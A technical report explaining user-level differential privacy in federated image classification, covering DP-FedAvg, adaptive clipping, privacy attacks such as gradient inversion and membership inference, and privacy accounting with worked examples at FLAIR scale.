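# The accuracy cost of user-level differential privacy in federated image classification, and the effect of ImageNet pretraining

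## Federated training, user-level privacy and how the cost is measured

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on many people's devices. The devices send back changes to the model and keep the photographs or messages that produced those changes. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a computation's output can depend on any one contributor's data. It is called user-level differential privacy when the limit covers everything a person contributes. Engineers obtain it by capping the size of each person's contribution and adding random noise, and the noise makes the finished model less accurate. In image classification the loss can be large, but it tends to be smaller when training starts from a model already trained on public images, usually those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

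### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its basic algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, and one of their examples was an app that predicts which photos the owner will look at again or share. Such photos are private and probably look rather different from those on public sites, so public photos would make poor training data.

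The algorithm runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks a random sample of users, the cohort, from the population of all users who could take part. It sends each picked device the current weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each device trains on its own data for a few passes, adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples to reduce the error on that batch, and sends the new weights back. The server averages them, counting each device in proportion to its number of examples, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round. In most later systems, each device sends only its update, the difference between the weights it received and its new ones.

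*Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) uses n for the population size and q for the probability that a given user is selected in a round, so the expected cohort size is qn. With a million users and q at 0.5 per cent, the server expects about 5,000 devices per round. The distinction matters because cohort size determines how much the noise is diluted when updates are averaged, while population size helps determine how much noise the privacy guarantee requires.

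Devices do several steps of training before reporting because their connections are slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and found that extra work on the device cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a single gradient step each time. Averaging separately trained networks does not obviously work, so they tested it on two small models for recognising handwritten digits. The average was bad when the models started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights it did better on the full training set than either model alone. In federated averaging, every device in a round starts from the same weights.

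### How updates and finished models leak

Keeping raw data on users' devices removes the large risk that someone steals or misuses a central store of it, but two other risks remain. The first is that the updates can reveal a user's data. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a text model with a separate input for each word, where the non-zero parts of a user's gradient show exactly which words that user typed.

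For images, the corresponding attack is gradient inversion. The attacker, typically whoever runs the server, has the model and one device's update. They start with a guess at the image, often plain noise, compute the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until the two updates match. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable pictures. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a strengthened version against modern image classifiers and object detectors and concluded that reconstruction is improbable in well-optimised current systems, even when the update comes from a single image. However, they assumed a server that follows the protocol and only looks at what it receives, and they left out attackers who have a model of what the victim's images are likely to look like, which can make the attack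 considerably stronger.

Uncertainty of this kind has practical effects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project was not extended. (It used tables of patient data, not images, and the regulator's general attitude to federated learning has since softened.)

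The finished model is the other risk, because anyone with access to its outputs can probe it. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) attacked a federated model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They blurred each picture they tested in five steps and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. It fell faster for pictures from the training set, apparently because the model relied on their fine detail. Given one training picture and one unseen picture, this score ranked the pair correctly 88 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the simpler method of using confidence alone. The experiment had only ten clients with 5,000 pictures each and no differential privacy, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a phone network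 with a hundred thousand users. The experiment does show that federated training alone doesn't stop the final model from leaking information about its training data.

Pretraining changes this risk too. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned publicly available ImageNet-pretrained models on other image data without differential privacy, then attacked the resulting classifiers. The attacker's advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) fell roughly with the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as much data halved it. Published results for models trained from scratch looked more vulnerable than this rule predicts. But the risk to the most exposed individual pictures fell much more slowly. By the group's extrapolation, a two-class problem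 would need about seven million examples per class before its most exposed picture was as safe as a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 would make it. Few datasets are that big, which is a fair argument for a formal guarantee.

### What the guarantee permits at ε = 2

Take a randomised training procedure M, and two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, which for now means that they differ in one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

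Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Either dataset can be D, so the inequality holds in both directions.

ε = 2 is the value in the benchmark that Song, Granqvist and Talwar (2022), in *FLAIR*, built at Apple from the photographs of real Flickr users. Since e² is about 7.4, no outcome of training can become more than 7.4 times as likely, or as unlikely, because one person took part, leaving aside the small allowance δ. The same factor limits what an onlooker can conclude. As *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* sets out, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds someone held beforehand by a likelihood ratio, and differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. Someone who thought it even odds that a given person was in the training data can end up at most 88 per cent sure. Someone who began at one in a thousand can't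 get past about 0.7 per cent.

The number can also be read as a limit on attacks. Under (2, δ) with a tiny δ, an attacker who accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of non-participants can detect at most 7.4 per cent of participants. At 10 per cent false alarms, the limit is 74 per cent. These limits usually overstate what an attacker can do. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines a privately trained image classifier whose single (ε, δ) pair seemed to allow 99.95 per cent detection at 10 per cent false alarms. A full analysis of the same training run put the limit at 61 per cent. The paper also shows that ε values computed at different δ are not comparable. For example, a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

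δ also has to be small relative to the number of users. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a procedure that publishes the full data of one person chosen at random from n people can still satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n. With 40,000 users, δ must be below 0.000025 to rule this out. They describe ε values up to 1 as conservative and the protection above that as less clear and more dependent on circumstances, which puts ε = 2 a little outside the conservative range. Their document is a draft that the US standards agency NIST replaced with a final version in 2025.

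### One photo or one person

The guarantee above depends on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. Under record-level privacy, which many papers call example-level, neighbours differ in a single record, such as one photo. If someone has 300 photos of the same home on their phone, then with ε = 2 an attacker can learn very little about whether any one photo was in the training set. But the other 299 show the same hallway, and the guarantee does not prevent the model from memorising it. Removing all of this person's photos takes 300 steps from neighbour to neighbour, and each step can multiply a probability by e², so the bound for the whole person is e⁶⁰⁰, which is too large to give any meaningful protection.

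Under user-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in all of one person's data. Removing the 300 photos is then a single step, so the factor of 7.4 applies to everything in that person's photos, including the hallway. Andrew and colleagues describe this as the stronger form and recommend it when people contribute many examples each. User-level and example-level privacy are the same when each person contributes exactly one example.

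In real datasets, people normally contribute different amounts of data. In *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with between one and 92 images per patient. Many medical studies protect each image separately, which gives the weakest protection to the patients with the most scans, who may well be the sickest. Kaiser and colleagues instead fixed a budget of ε = 8 for each patient and divided it among that patient's images. Performance dropped sharply when they divided the budget as though every patient had the maximum number of images. When they used each patient's actual number, the scores came close to those of record-level training. They trained centrally on a single dataset, so the result doesn't show that user-level privacy would cause only a small loss of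 accuracy in a federated system.

### Who adds the noise

In the central model of differential privacy, the server receives the updates, limits the influence of each one, and adds noise once to the sum. This protects users from anyone who sees only the trained models, but they have to trust the server with their individual updates. In the local model, each device adds enough noise to hide its own update from everyone, including the server, before sending it.

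The local model adds far more noise than the central model. If each of 5,000 devices adds independent noise of a given size, the errors partly cancel, and the noise in the sum is about √5000, or 71, times as large as one device's noise. A central server can protect the same sum by adding noise of roughly that size once, so at a similar strength of guarantee the average update is about 71 times as noisy under the local model. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) also lists a distributed model. In the usual version, each device adds a small part of the total noise, and cryptography lets the server see only the sum. The FLAIR benchmark uses central noise, so its results reflect the lower noise level.

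### Two scores for many labels

In multi-label classification, the model scores each class separately for whether it appears in the image, so several classes can be correct at once. A photograph of a dinner table, for example, may contain food, a plant and a candle. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most classes are absent from most images, so a model that predicts every class is absent is right on nearly every prediction.

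Average precision (AP) is the usual replacement. To compute it for one class, we sort all the images by the model's score for that class, from highest to lowest. At each image that contains the class, we calculate the share of images up to and including that one that contain it. AP is the mean of these shares, and a perfect ordering gives 100. Per-class AP is the unweighted mean of the APs for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Overall AP is a single AP computed over all image–class pairs in one list, and common classes dominate it because they account for most of the correct pairs.

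Per-class AP and overall AP can differ widely, even on a set of ten photos. Eight contain a tree and one contains a harp. The model gives the eight tree photos its highest tree scores, so the AP for trees is 100. Its harp scores are all close to zero, and the photo with the harp ranks last of the ten, so the AP for harps is 10. Per-class AP is the mean of the two, 55. Overall AP ranks all twenty photo-label pairs together, nine of which are correct. The eight tree pairs come first, each with a precision of 100, and the harp pair comes last, with a precision of 9 out of 20, or 45. The mean over the nine is about 94. Someone who sees only this figure would not suspect that the model cannot find a harp.

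### The privacy cost in points and in per cent

The privacy cost is the drop in score when differential privacy is added to federated training, given either in points or as a percentage of the score without differential privacy. The baseline has to be federated training because federated training itself lowers the score compared with training on pooled data, even without added noise.

The class that loses the most accuracy under differential privacy can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or in per cent, so one number isn't enough. Song and colleagues trained a model on FLAIR from random weights and reported the AP for each class. Differential privacy lowered the AP from 86.0 to 65.9 for *structure*, the most common class, and from 8.2 to 0.2 for *religion*, the rarest. *Structure* lost more points (20.1 against 8.0), but *religion* lost a larger share of its score (98 per cent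 against 23 per cent).

The percentage is the more accurate measure here. Ranking images at random gives an AP about equal to the share of images that contain the class. *Religion* appears in roughly 0.2 per cent of images, so the private model had learned almost nothing about it. The common class, *structure*, appears in about half of the images, so its score of 65.9 is not very far above chance either.

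Percentage losses also mislead when the non-private scores differ, and pretraining changes those scores. If pretraining raises the non-private score from 50 to 80 and noise lowers the score by 20 points in both cases, the percentage loss falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Many papers, including FLAIR, write a relative drop simply as "%", which is easy to misread as points.

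## The training algorithm and adaptive clipping

In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) added the noise and the cap on each user's update to federated averaging. The resulting algorithm is now usually called DP-FedAvg. They trained a next-word model for phone keyboards on Reddit posts, but the algorithm works the same way for image classifiers because it treats an update as a list of numbers.

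### One private round

In each round, the server includes each user in the cohort independently with probability q, so the cohort's size varies around qn. The privacy calculation depends on this random sampling, because any one user is probably absent from any given round.

Each chosen device trains as in ordinary federated averaging and then measures the length of its update Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds the clipping norm C, the device shrinks the whole update to length C:

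Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖).

With C = 2, for example, a device multiplies every entry of an update of length 5 by 0.4 and leaves an update of length 1.5 unchanged. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction. The device clips the result of all its local training, not the gradient of each photo. The guarantee is user-level because this single cap covers everything the person contributed to the round.

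The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by the expected cohort size:

average = (Σ Δ′ + noise) / qn, where the noise has standard deviation zC.

Here z is the noise multiplier. The server divides by the expected cohort size because the actual size depends on who took part. Dividing by the actual size would double the bound on one person's influence, because adding that person would change both the sum and the divisor. McMahan and colleagues tried both divisors and found that models trained just as well with the fixed one.

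Finally, the server multiplies the noisy average by a server learning rate and adds it to the model. Andrew and colleagues also use momentum, which blends each round's average with those of earlier rounds. Neither step weakens the privacy guarantee, because both use only averages that already contain the noise. No computation on a private result can make it less private unless it uses the data again, a property called post-processing.

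After the division, the noise on each weight has standard deviation zC/qn. In one of the Reddit settings, C was 15, z was 1 and the expected cohort was 1,250 users, which gives 0.012 per weight. The model had 1.35 million weights, so the noise vector had a length of about 0.012 × √1,350,000, or 14. Clipping limited each user's update to a length of 15, and the average of many updates is normally much shorter than the longest of them because users' updates point in different directions. The noise in a single round was therefore probably larger than the average update. Training still works because the noise is independent from round to round and partly cancels, while the useful part of the updates accumulates.

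With 5,000 users per round, the noise fell to 0.003 per weight, and the model predicted the next word correctly 17.49 per cent of the time, against 17.62 per cent for ordinary federated averaging. With 1,250 users it reached 16.33 per cent. The 5,000-user setting had a guarantee of ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and needed about 60 times as much computation as the baseline. McMahan and colleagues therefore describe privacy as requiring more computation rather than a loss of accuracy, but this holds only for a large population, and theirs had 763,430 users. They estimated these accuracies from smaller runs, with 100 users per round and the same noise per weight, after checking that runs with 100 and 1,250 users gave almost identical curves.

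They also tested whether noise pushes a model towards common words, which would be the language equivalent of losing FLAIR's rare classes. They saw little difference until the noise was large enough to damage the model generally. At that point, its bias towards common words matched that of equally weak models trained with less noise.

### Too low or too high

The noise is proportional to the clipping norm C, so halving C halves the noise. But a low C distorts the average update. For example, if a model has one weight and three users have updates of +1, +1 and −4, the true average is −0.67. With C = 1, the third update shrinks to −1 and the average becomes +0.33, so the model moves in the wrong direction. If users with unusual photos have the largest updates, clipping reduces the influence of those photos the most.

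Once the clipping norm C exceeds the length of nearly every update, raising it further preserves almost no more of the updates but still increases the noise in proportion to C.

Once the clipping norm C is smaller than the length of every update, lowering it further no longer reduces the noise relative to the signal. Every device sends a vector of length exactly C, so the signal and the noise both scale with C. Halving C and doubling the server learning rate then gives the same training run. Experimenters therefore have to tune C and the server learning rate together.

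The best clipping norm also changes during training. In the Reddit experiments, norms between 10 and 12.6 worked well early on, but after 4,885 rounds, lowering the norm to 7.9 worked better than keeping it in that range. McMahan and colleagues reduced the noise in proportion to the norm, keeping z fixed, so the privacy loss per round stayed the same.

They also compared flat clipping, which caps the whole update, with per-layer clipping, which caps each layer's part separately so that large changes in one layer do not shrink the others. Without noise, either kind worked about equally well for norms between 10 and 20.

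Even when a wide range of clipping norms works, practitioners need to know roughly where that range lies. Andrew and colleagues found typical update lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six tasks. The length depends on the model, the loss function, the amount of data on each device and the learning rate, so a norm from one project may be useless in another. Searching for a good norm by repeated training also uses private data in every run. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under a standard method for choosing privately among trial runs, the final ε is slightly more than three times that of a single run. With a total budget of ε = 2, each candidate would have to be trained at about ε = 0.67, which requires much more noise.

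### Deriving the adaptive rule

Andrew and colleagues replaced the fixed clipping norm with one that tracks a target quantile γ of the users' update lengths. With γ = 0.5 the target is the median, so the devices shorten about half of the updates and leave the rest unchanged.

To find this quantile without collecting the lengths, they used a loss function that has its minimum there. For an update of length X, the loss is (1 − γ)(C − X) if X is at most C, and γ(X − C) if X is greater. As C increases, the slope is 1 − γ in the first case and −γ in the second. Averaged over all users, the slope is

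(1 − γ) · Pr[X ≤ C] − γ · Pr[X > C] = Pr[X ≤ C] − γ.

This equals zero when a share γ of the updates have norm at most C, which makes C the γ-quantile of the update norms. The server can therefore find C by gradient descent, and it needs only one bit from each device, indicating whether the norm of its update was at most the current C.

Let b be the share of devices that report yes. Plain gradient descent would subtract η(b − γ) from C, where η is a step size. That moves C by at most η per round, which is far too slow if C is wrong by a factor of 100, and it can push a small C below zero. Andrew and colleagues multiply instead:

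C ← C · exp(−η(b − γ)).

Suppose η is 0.2, the target is the median, and 70 per cent of the updates are within the clipping norm C. Then C is too high, and the server multiplies it by e^(−0.04), or 0.96. If every update is longer than C, b is zero and C grows by a factor of e^(0.1), about 10.5 per cent, each round. It then grows tenfold in 23 rounds, though Andrew and colleagues give the figure as about 25. With a lower target, C grows more slowly. At the 0.1 quantile, the target in the FLAIR benchmark, a tenfold increase would take about 115 rounds with the same η.

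The bits reveal something about users' data too, so the server adds Gaussian noise to their sum before using it. One extra user changes that sum by at most 1, and subtracting one half from every bit beforehand reduces the change to one half in either direction. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the noise on the bits, the server can treat the update and the bit as one longer vector. To keep the combined noise multiplier at z, it has to raise the multiplier on the updates to

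z_Δ = (z⁻² − (2σ_b)⁻²)^(−1/2).

Andrew and colleagues recommend setting σ_b to one twentieth of the cohort size. With 100 users per round, σ_b is 5, and for z = 1 the formula gives z_Δ = 1.005. The adaptive rule adds 0.5 per cent more noise to the model, and this increase shrinks as the cohort grows. The noisy share b is within 0.1 of the true share about 95 per cent of the time. An error of 0.15 would change C by only 3 per cent.

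They advise starting with a clipping norm that is clearly too low, and used 0.1 for every task. With a low start, updates are heavily clipped for a few dozen rounds while C rises. A start ten times too high also takes about 23 rounds to correct, but during those rounds the server adds up to ten times too much noise to a model that has barely begun to learn.

### The median against the best fixed norm

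Andrew and colleagues tested the rule on six public federated learning tasks with 100 users per round. They first ran it without noise to find the range of update lengths, and spread five fixed clipping norms across that range. They then trained with each fixed norm and with five target quantiles, at several noise levels. For each task, they took the highest noise level that kept the validation score within 5 per cent of the score without noise, and at that level compared the median rule with the fixed norm that did best on the validation data.

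| Task | Noise multiplier | Best fixed norm | Score, median rule | Score, best fixed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 0.03 | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| EMNIST character recognition | 0.10 | 0.37 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| EMNIST autoencoder (error, lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Shakespeare text prediction | 0.10 | 0.95 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| StackOverflow next word | 0.01 | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
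| StackOverflow tags | 0.01 | 16.0 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

On five tasks, clipping to the median update norm did as well as the best fixed norm, which can be found only by searching. On predicting the tags of StackOverflow questions, where very heavy clipping worked best, it scored 4.6 points lower than the best fixed norm. A fixed norm is also hard to tune by hand on that task, since the validation score fell from 55.1 at a norm of 16 to 51.8 at 27.3, the next value tried.

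The test has two limits. On both StackOverflow tasks the best fixed norm was the lowest of the five, so an even lower one might have beaten the median by more. The noise multipliers, 0.01 to 0.1 with 100 users per round, were also too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. Andrew and colleagues chose them to find the point where accuracy starts to fall. They then argued that scaling the noise multiplier and the number of users per round by the same factor leaves the noise in the average unchanged, so the results should carry over to large populations. For CIFAR-100 the factor is 23.5, giving a noise multiplier of 0.705 and 2,350 users per round. They calculated that this would give ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁹ if the task had a million users, but they did not run it at that scale.

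### The German keyboard model

Google has used adaptive clipping at scale on models for its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds with adaptive clipping. The German model that Google eventually launched used a fixed clipping norm and needed 930 rounds in total.

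They attribute this kind of failure to large noise at the start. Google's training algorithm probably made it harder to recover. A company can't choose phones uniformly at random, because phones take part only when they are charging and on a suitable connection. Google therefore used DP-FTRL, which does not need random sampling and adds noise that is correlated across rounds. DP-FTRL assumes a constant clipping norm, so Xu and colleagues had the server update its estimate of the median every round but apply the new value only when the algorithm restarted, at round 128 and every 1,024 rounds after that. If the starting norm is too high, the server adds too much noise for 128 rounds. It then sets the next norm using updates to a model that this noise has damaged, and keeps that norm for another 1,024 rounds.

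The noise level was also high. Google used a noise multiplier of 7 with 6,500 phones per round. Relative to cohort size, that is about the same as a multiplier of 0.1 with 100 users, the highest level that Andrew and colleagues tested. Their next-word task had already lost more than 5 per cent at 0.03. The comparison is rough because correlated noise behaves differently.

Xu and colleagues started adaptive clipping from a small norm on the British English model. Accuracy lagged at first, then caught up with a fixed-norm run. The estimated median settled, so they could fix the norm at 5. After that, they usually ran adaptive clipping with a small cohort of 500 phones to find a norm and a server learning rate, then trained the final model with that norm fixed and 6,500 phones per round. A fixed norm did as well as adaptive clipping or slightly better, and was more robust with large cohorts.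 They later found that the same norm and learning rate suited their various languages, so even the small runs seemed unnecessary. Their published guarantees do not count the privacy loss from this tuning, which they describe as modest.

Adaptive clipping is thus useful for finding a clipping norm, even where training with it is risky. The user still has to choose some parameters. Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.dp_adaptive_clipping*, part of a widely used open-source framework for federated learning, has settings for the starting norm, the target quantile, the step size and the noise on the clipped count.

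### Newer rules and whether they keep the norm private

A clipping norm computed from users' data can leak information about that data, so some methods keep it fixed. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) sets C to 1.0 for every client, on the grounds that reporting gradient sizes to the server would create another privacy risk. The noised one-bit reports of Andrew and colleagues largely address this concern, but several recent methods adapt the norm using other signals, and most of these methods protect single records instead of whole users.

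*DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects whole users and uses the first round to choose a starting value for the clipping norm C. Each device trains, clips its update to several fractions of its length, adds simulated noise to each version, and finds the one whose loss is closest to that of the original update. It reports the corresponding norm by marking one of 27 candidates. The server adds noise to the counts and picks the candidate with the highest noisy count. After that, whenever the model's loss on a public validation set falls by some percentage, the server lowers C by the same percentage. It never raises C, and these adjustments use no further private data.

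Mehmood and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model across 1,000 simulated users. On a task with two possible answers, at ε = 2, their method reached 67.7 per cent accuracy. The quantile rule of Andrew and colleagues reached 54.9 per cent, little better than guessing, and training without privacy reached 92.3 per cent. The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Mehmood and colleagues gave the older methods only a third of the privacy budget, to account for tuning, and they did not tune the quantile rule's starting clipping norm, which they think explains its low accuracy. With the full budget and default settings, the quantile rule still reached only 55.7 per cent.

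Mehmood and colleagues ran no image tasks, but in their experiments the shrinking rule seems to matter more than the private choice of a starting norm. Their method did better in five of seven settings when it started at 8 than when it chose the starting norm privately. The shrinking rule depends on public data that resembles the users' data, and in these tests the "public" set was the benchmark's own validation data. Accuracy at ε = 2 fell from 67.7 to 55.0 per cent when they replaced this set with noisy losses from the users.

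DC-SGD covers images, but it protects single examples in central training and does not address federated learning. At each step, the server builds a noised histogram of gradient lengths and uses it to set the clipping norm C. One version sets C at a chosen percentile of the histogram. The other estimates the error from clipping and the error from noise for each possible C, and picks the value that minimizes their sum. The privacy calculation accounts for the noised histogram, so the choice of C is private. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, Wei and colleagues report a gain of 10.62 per cent for the second version over the other methods when the privacy loss from tuning those methods was counted. When it was not counted, they describe the results as comparable or better. Much of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding a search for C.

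Another way to keep the clipping norm private is to choose it without using users' data. *PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates training on a public dataset at many combinations of ε and C, and fits a curve that gives the best norm for each ε. Each client takes its norm from that curve, uses it for the first 60 per cent of the rounds, and then gradually lowers it to a tenth of that value on a fixed schedule. Each client adds its own noise. The guarantee covers single records and does not hide whether a client took part. The norm reveals nothing about the clients' data, but how well it works depends on how closely the public data match theirs. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 26 per cent over fixed norms.

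A third approach, which post-processing allows, computes the clipping norm from updates that already contain noise. *Adap DP-FL* (2022) sets each client's norm to a constant times the length of its noised gradient from the previous round, and its privacy guarantee covers single records. The weakness is that this length includes the noise, which can be as long as the signal in a model with a million weights, as the Reddit example showed.

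*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of already noised updates in the same way. It reports one of the few tests on images, with ten clients, ε = 8 and noise meant to protect single samples. Removing adaptive clipping from the full method lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on a set of house-number photographs and 0.2 on a third image set. Removing either of the other two components lowered accuracy more. Each client also sends the server its raw validation score every round, which the noise does not protect.

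In *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026) have each client set each layer's clipping norm to the exact median of its per-record gradient lengths, without protecting that median, and then add Laplace noise scaled to the norm. They state the guarantee as conditional on the norm. But changing one record can change the median and so the scale of the noise, while the standard proof for Laplace noise requires the same scale on both neighbouring datasets. If the scales differ, the ratio of probabilities has no upper limit for extreme outputs, so the stated ε does not hold for the whole procedure. They tested the method on a small regression problem whose target is the sum of two inputs plus one. Training took 2,270 rounds with a privacy budget of 0.1 per layer per round, which would total 227 per layer by simple addition.

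## How much noise the guarantee requires and what it prevents

Adding up ε over the training rounds gives a valid but very pessimistic total. With this method, a federated model trained for 5,000 rounds would have no useful guarantee unless the noise were enormous. Privacy accounting computes a smaller total that is still valid. It determines the noise multiplier, and therefore much of the accuracy loss.

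### How privacy loss adds up over rounds

Suppose an attacker sees the model produced by one round. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that model if a given person took part and its probability if they did not. If the round satisfies ε₀-differential privacy with δ = 0, the loss lies between −ε₀ and ε₀. Because the noise is fresh in each round, the loss is positive in some rounds, which suggests that the person took part, and negative in others, which suggests that they did not. Simple addition instead assumes that the loss is +ε₀ in every round.

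*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) explains why the total privacy loss grows slowly. The variance of each round's loss is at most ε₀², and the sum of many independent losses approximately follows a bell curve. For 5,000 rounds at ε₀ = 0.01, adding the per-round limits gives 50. But the average loss per round is at most ε₀²/2, so the expected total is at most 0.25, and its standard deviation is at most 0.01 × √5000, or 0.71. The probability of a total above 3.5 is then about two in a million, so the run satisfies roughly (3.5, 0.000002)-differential privacy.

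The bell curve is only an approximation, and it is least reliable in the far tail, where δ lies. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) therefore bounds the tail using moments of the loss, which are the averages of e^(λ·loss) for various values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add up over rounds. Each λ gives a valid ε at the chosen δ, and the method takes the smallest. Song and colleagues used this method, the moments accountant, to set the noise for FLAIR.

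Newer accountants either follow the same plan or compute the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically. *pfl-research*, a simulation library from Apple (Granqvist, Song and colleagues, 2024), includes two numerical accountants and one based on Rényi differential privacy, which is closely related to the moments method.

### Why a random, hidden cohort helps

A person whom the server does not pick in a round loses no privacy in that round. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as a limit on how often an attacker can detect that a person is in the population. In a round with a noise multiplier of 1.06, an attacker with a 1 per cent false alarm rate can detect the person at most 8.3 per cent of the time, if the attacker knows that the person would have been in the cohort had they joined the population. If the server instead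 picks each user with probability 0.5 per cent and keeps its choice secret, the limit falls to 0.005 × 8.3 + 0.995 × 1, or 1.04 per cent, barely above the 1 per cent that guessing would achieve.

This saving, called amplification by sampling, requires the cohort to be random and secret. Song and colleagues assume that the server samples each user independently and that the attacker never learns who was chosen. The guarantee is weaker against anyone who runs the server or can see which phones connected, because they can tell who was in the cohort.

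McMahan and colleagues calculated that ε grows faster over a long run when more users are sampled per round. With a million users and a noise multiplier of 1, sampling 1,000 users per round gave ε = 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 1.39 after 10,000. Sampling 10,000 users per round gave 3.06 and 8.49. A larger population lowers ε if the number of users per round stays the same. Their Reddit run with 5,000 users per round had ε = 4.6, and the same training with 100 million users would have had ε = 1.2 with the same noise.

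### A worked example at the scale of FLAIR

The example uses ε = 2, 5,000 rounds, 5,000 users per round and a model with 11.2 million trained weights, as in the FLAIR benchmark. The method is the central-limit approximation of Bu and colleagues. It replaces the whole training run with a simpler puzzle: telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1, whose centres lie a distance μ apart, from a single draw. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the formula in a compact form. With sampling rate q, T rounds and noise multiplier z,

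μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/z²) − 1)).

A second formula links μ to the privacy budget, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

FLAIR has 41,131 training users, and Song and colleagues set δ to n^(−1.1), which is 0.0000084. With ε = 2, the second formula gives μ = 0.497. The sampling rate is 5,000/41,131, or 12.2 per cent, so the first formula gives z = 17.3. The server divides the noisy sum by 5,000, so the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 17.3C/5,000, or 0.0035C, where C is the clipping norm. The length of the whole noise vector is this standard deviation times about 3,347, the square root of the number of weights, which gives 11.6C.

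With a million users, the same steps give the right-hand column below.

| | 41,131 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection per round | 12.2% | 0.5% |
| Expected rounds per user | 608 | 25 |
| δ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| μ | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| Noise multiplier, central limit | 17.3 | 1.06 |
| Total noise length, central limit | 11.6C | 0.71C |
| Noise multiplier, Rényi accountant | 18.7 | 1.15 |
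| Total noise length, Rényi accountant | 12.5C | 0.77C |

The last two rows check the central-limit approximation. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) warns that central-limit results are approximations, not strict upper bounds, so nobody should certify a deployed model with them. The Rényi accountant gives an upper bound on ε and requires 8 per cent more noise in both cases. Another version of the approximation, which *Counting on Dummies* (2026) takes from work by Feldman and Shenfeld, has an extra factor of 1/(1 − q) under the square root. This factor raises 17.3 to 18.5 and hardly changes 1.06.

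The gap can be wider when the noise multiplier is small. For the Reddit run with 5,000 users per round, the central-limit formula gives ε = 3.6, while McMahan and colleagues obtained 4.6 from the moments accountant. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) sensibly uses a central-limit figure to make the guarantee readable and a numerical accountant to set the noise.

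The average update has a length of at most about C, so with 41,131 users the noise in one round is at least 11 times as long as the signal. With a million users, the noise is a little shorter than the longest possible average update. As in the Reddit experiments, training relies on the signal accumulating faster than the noise. Over 5,000 rounds, the noise in the running total grows by a factor of √5000, or about 71, while a signal that always points the same way grows by a factor of 5,000.

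### Which settings change the noise

When z is well above 1, e^(1/z²) − 1 is close to 1/z², and the two steps above collapse into one expression for the length of the noise in the average:

noise length ≈ C · √(T · d) / (μ · n),

where d is the number of trained weights and n the population. The cohort size has dropped out. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proved the underlying fact: over many rounds, the noise multiplier needed for a fixed budget becomes proportional to the sampling rate. If the server picks twice as many users, it has to add twice as much noise to the sum, and dividing by twice as many users cancels the difference.

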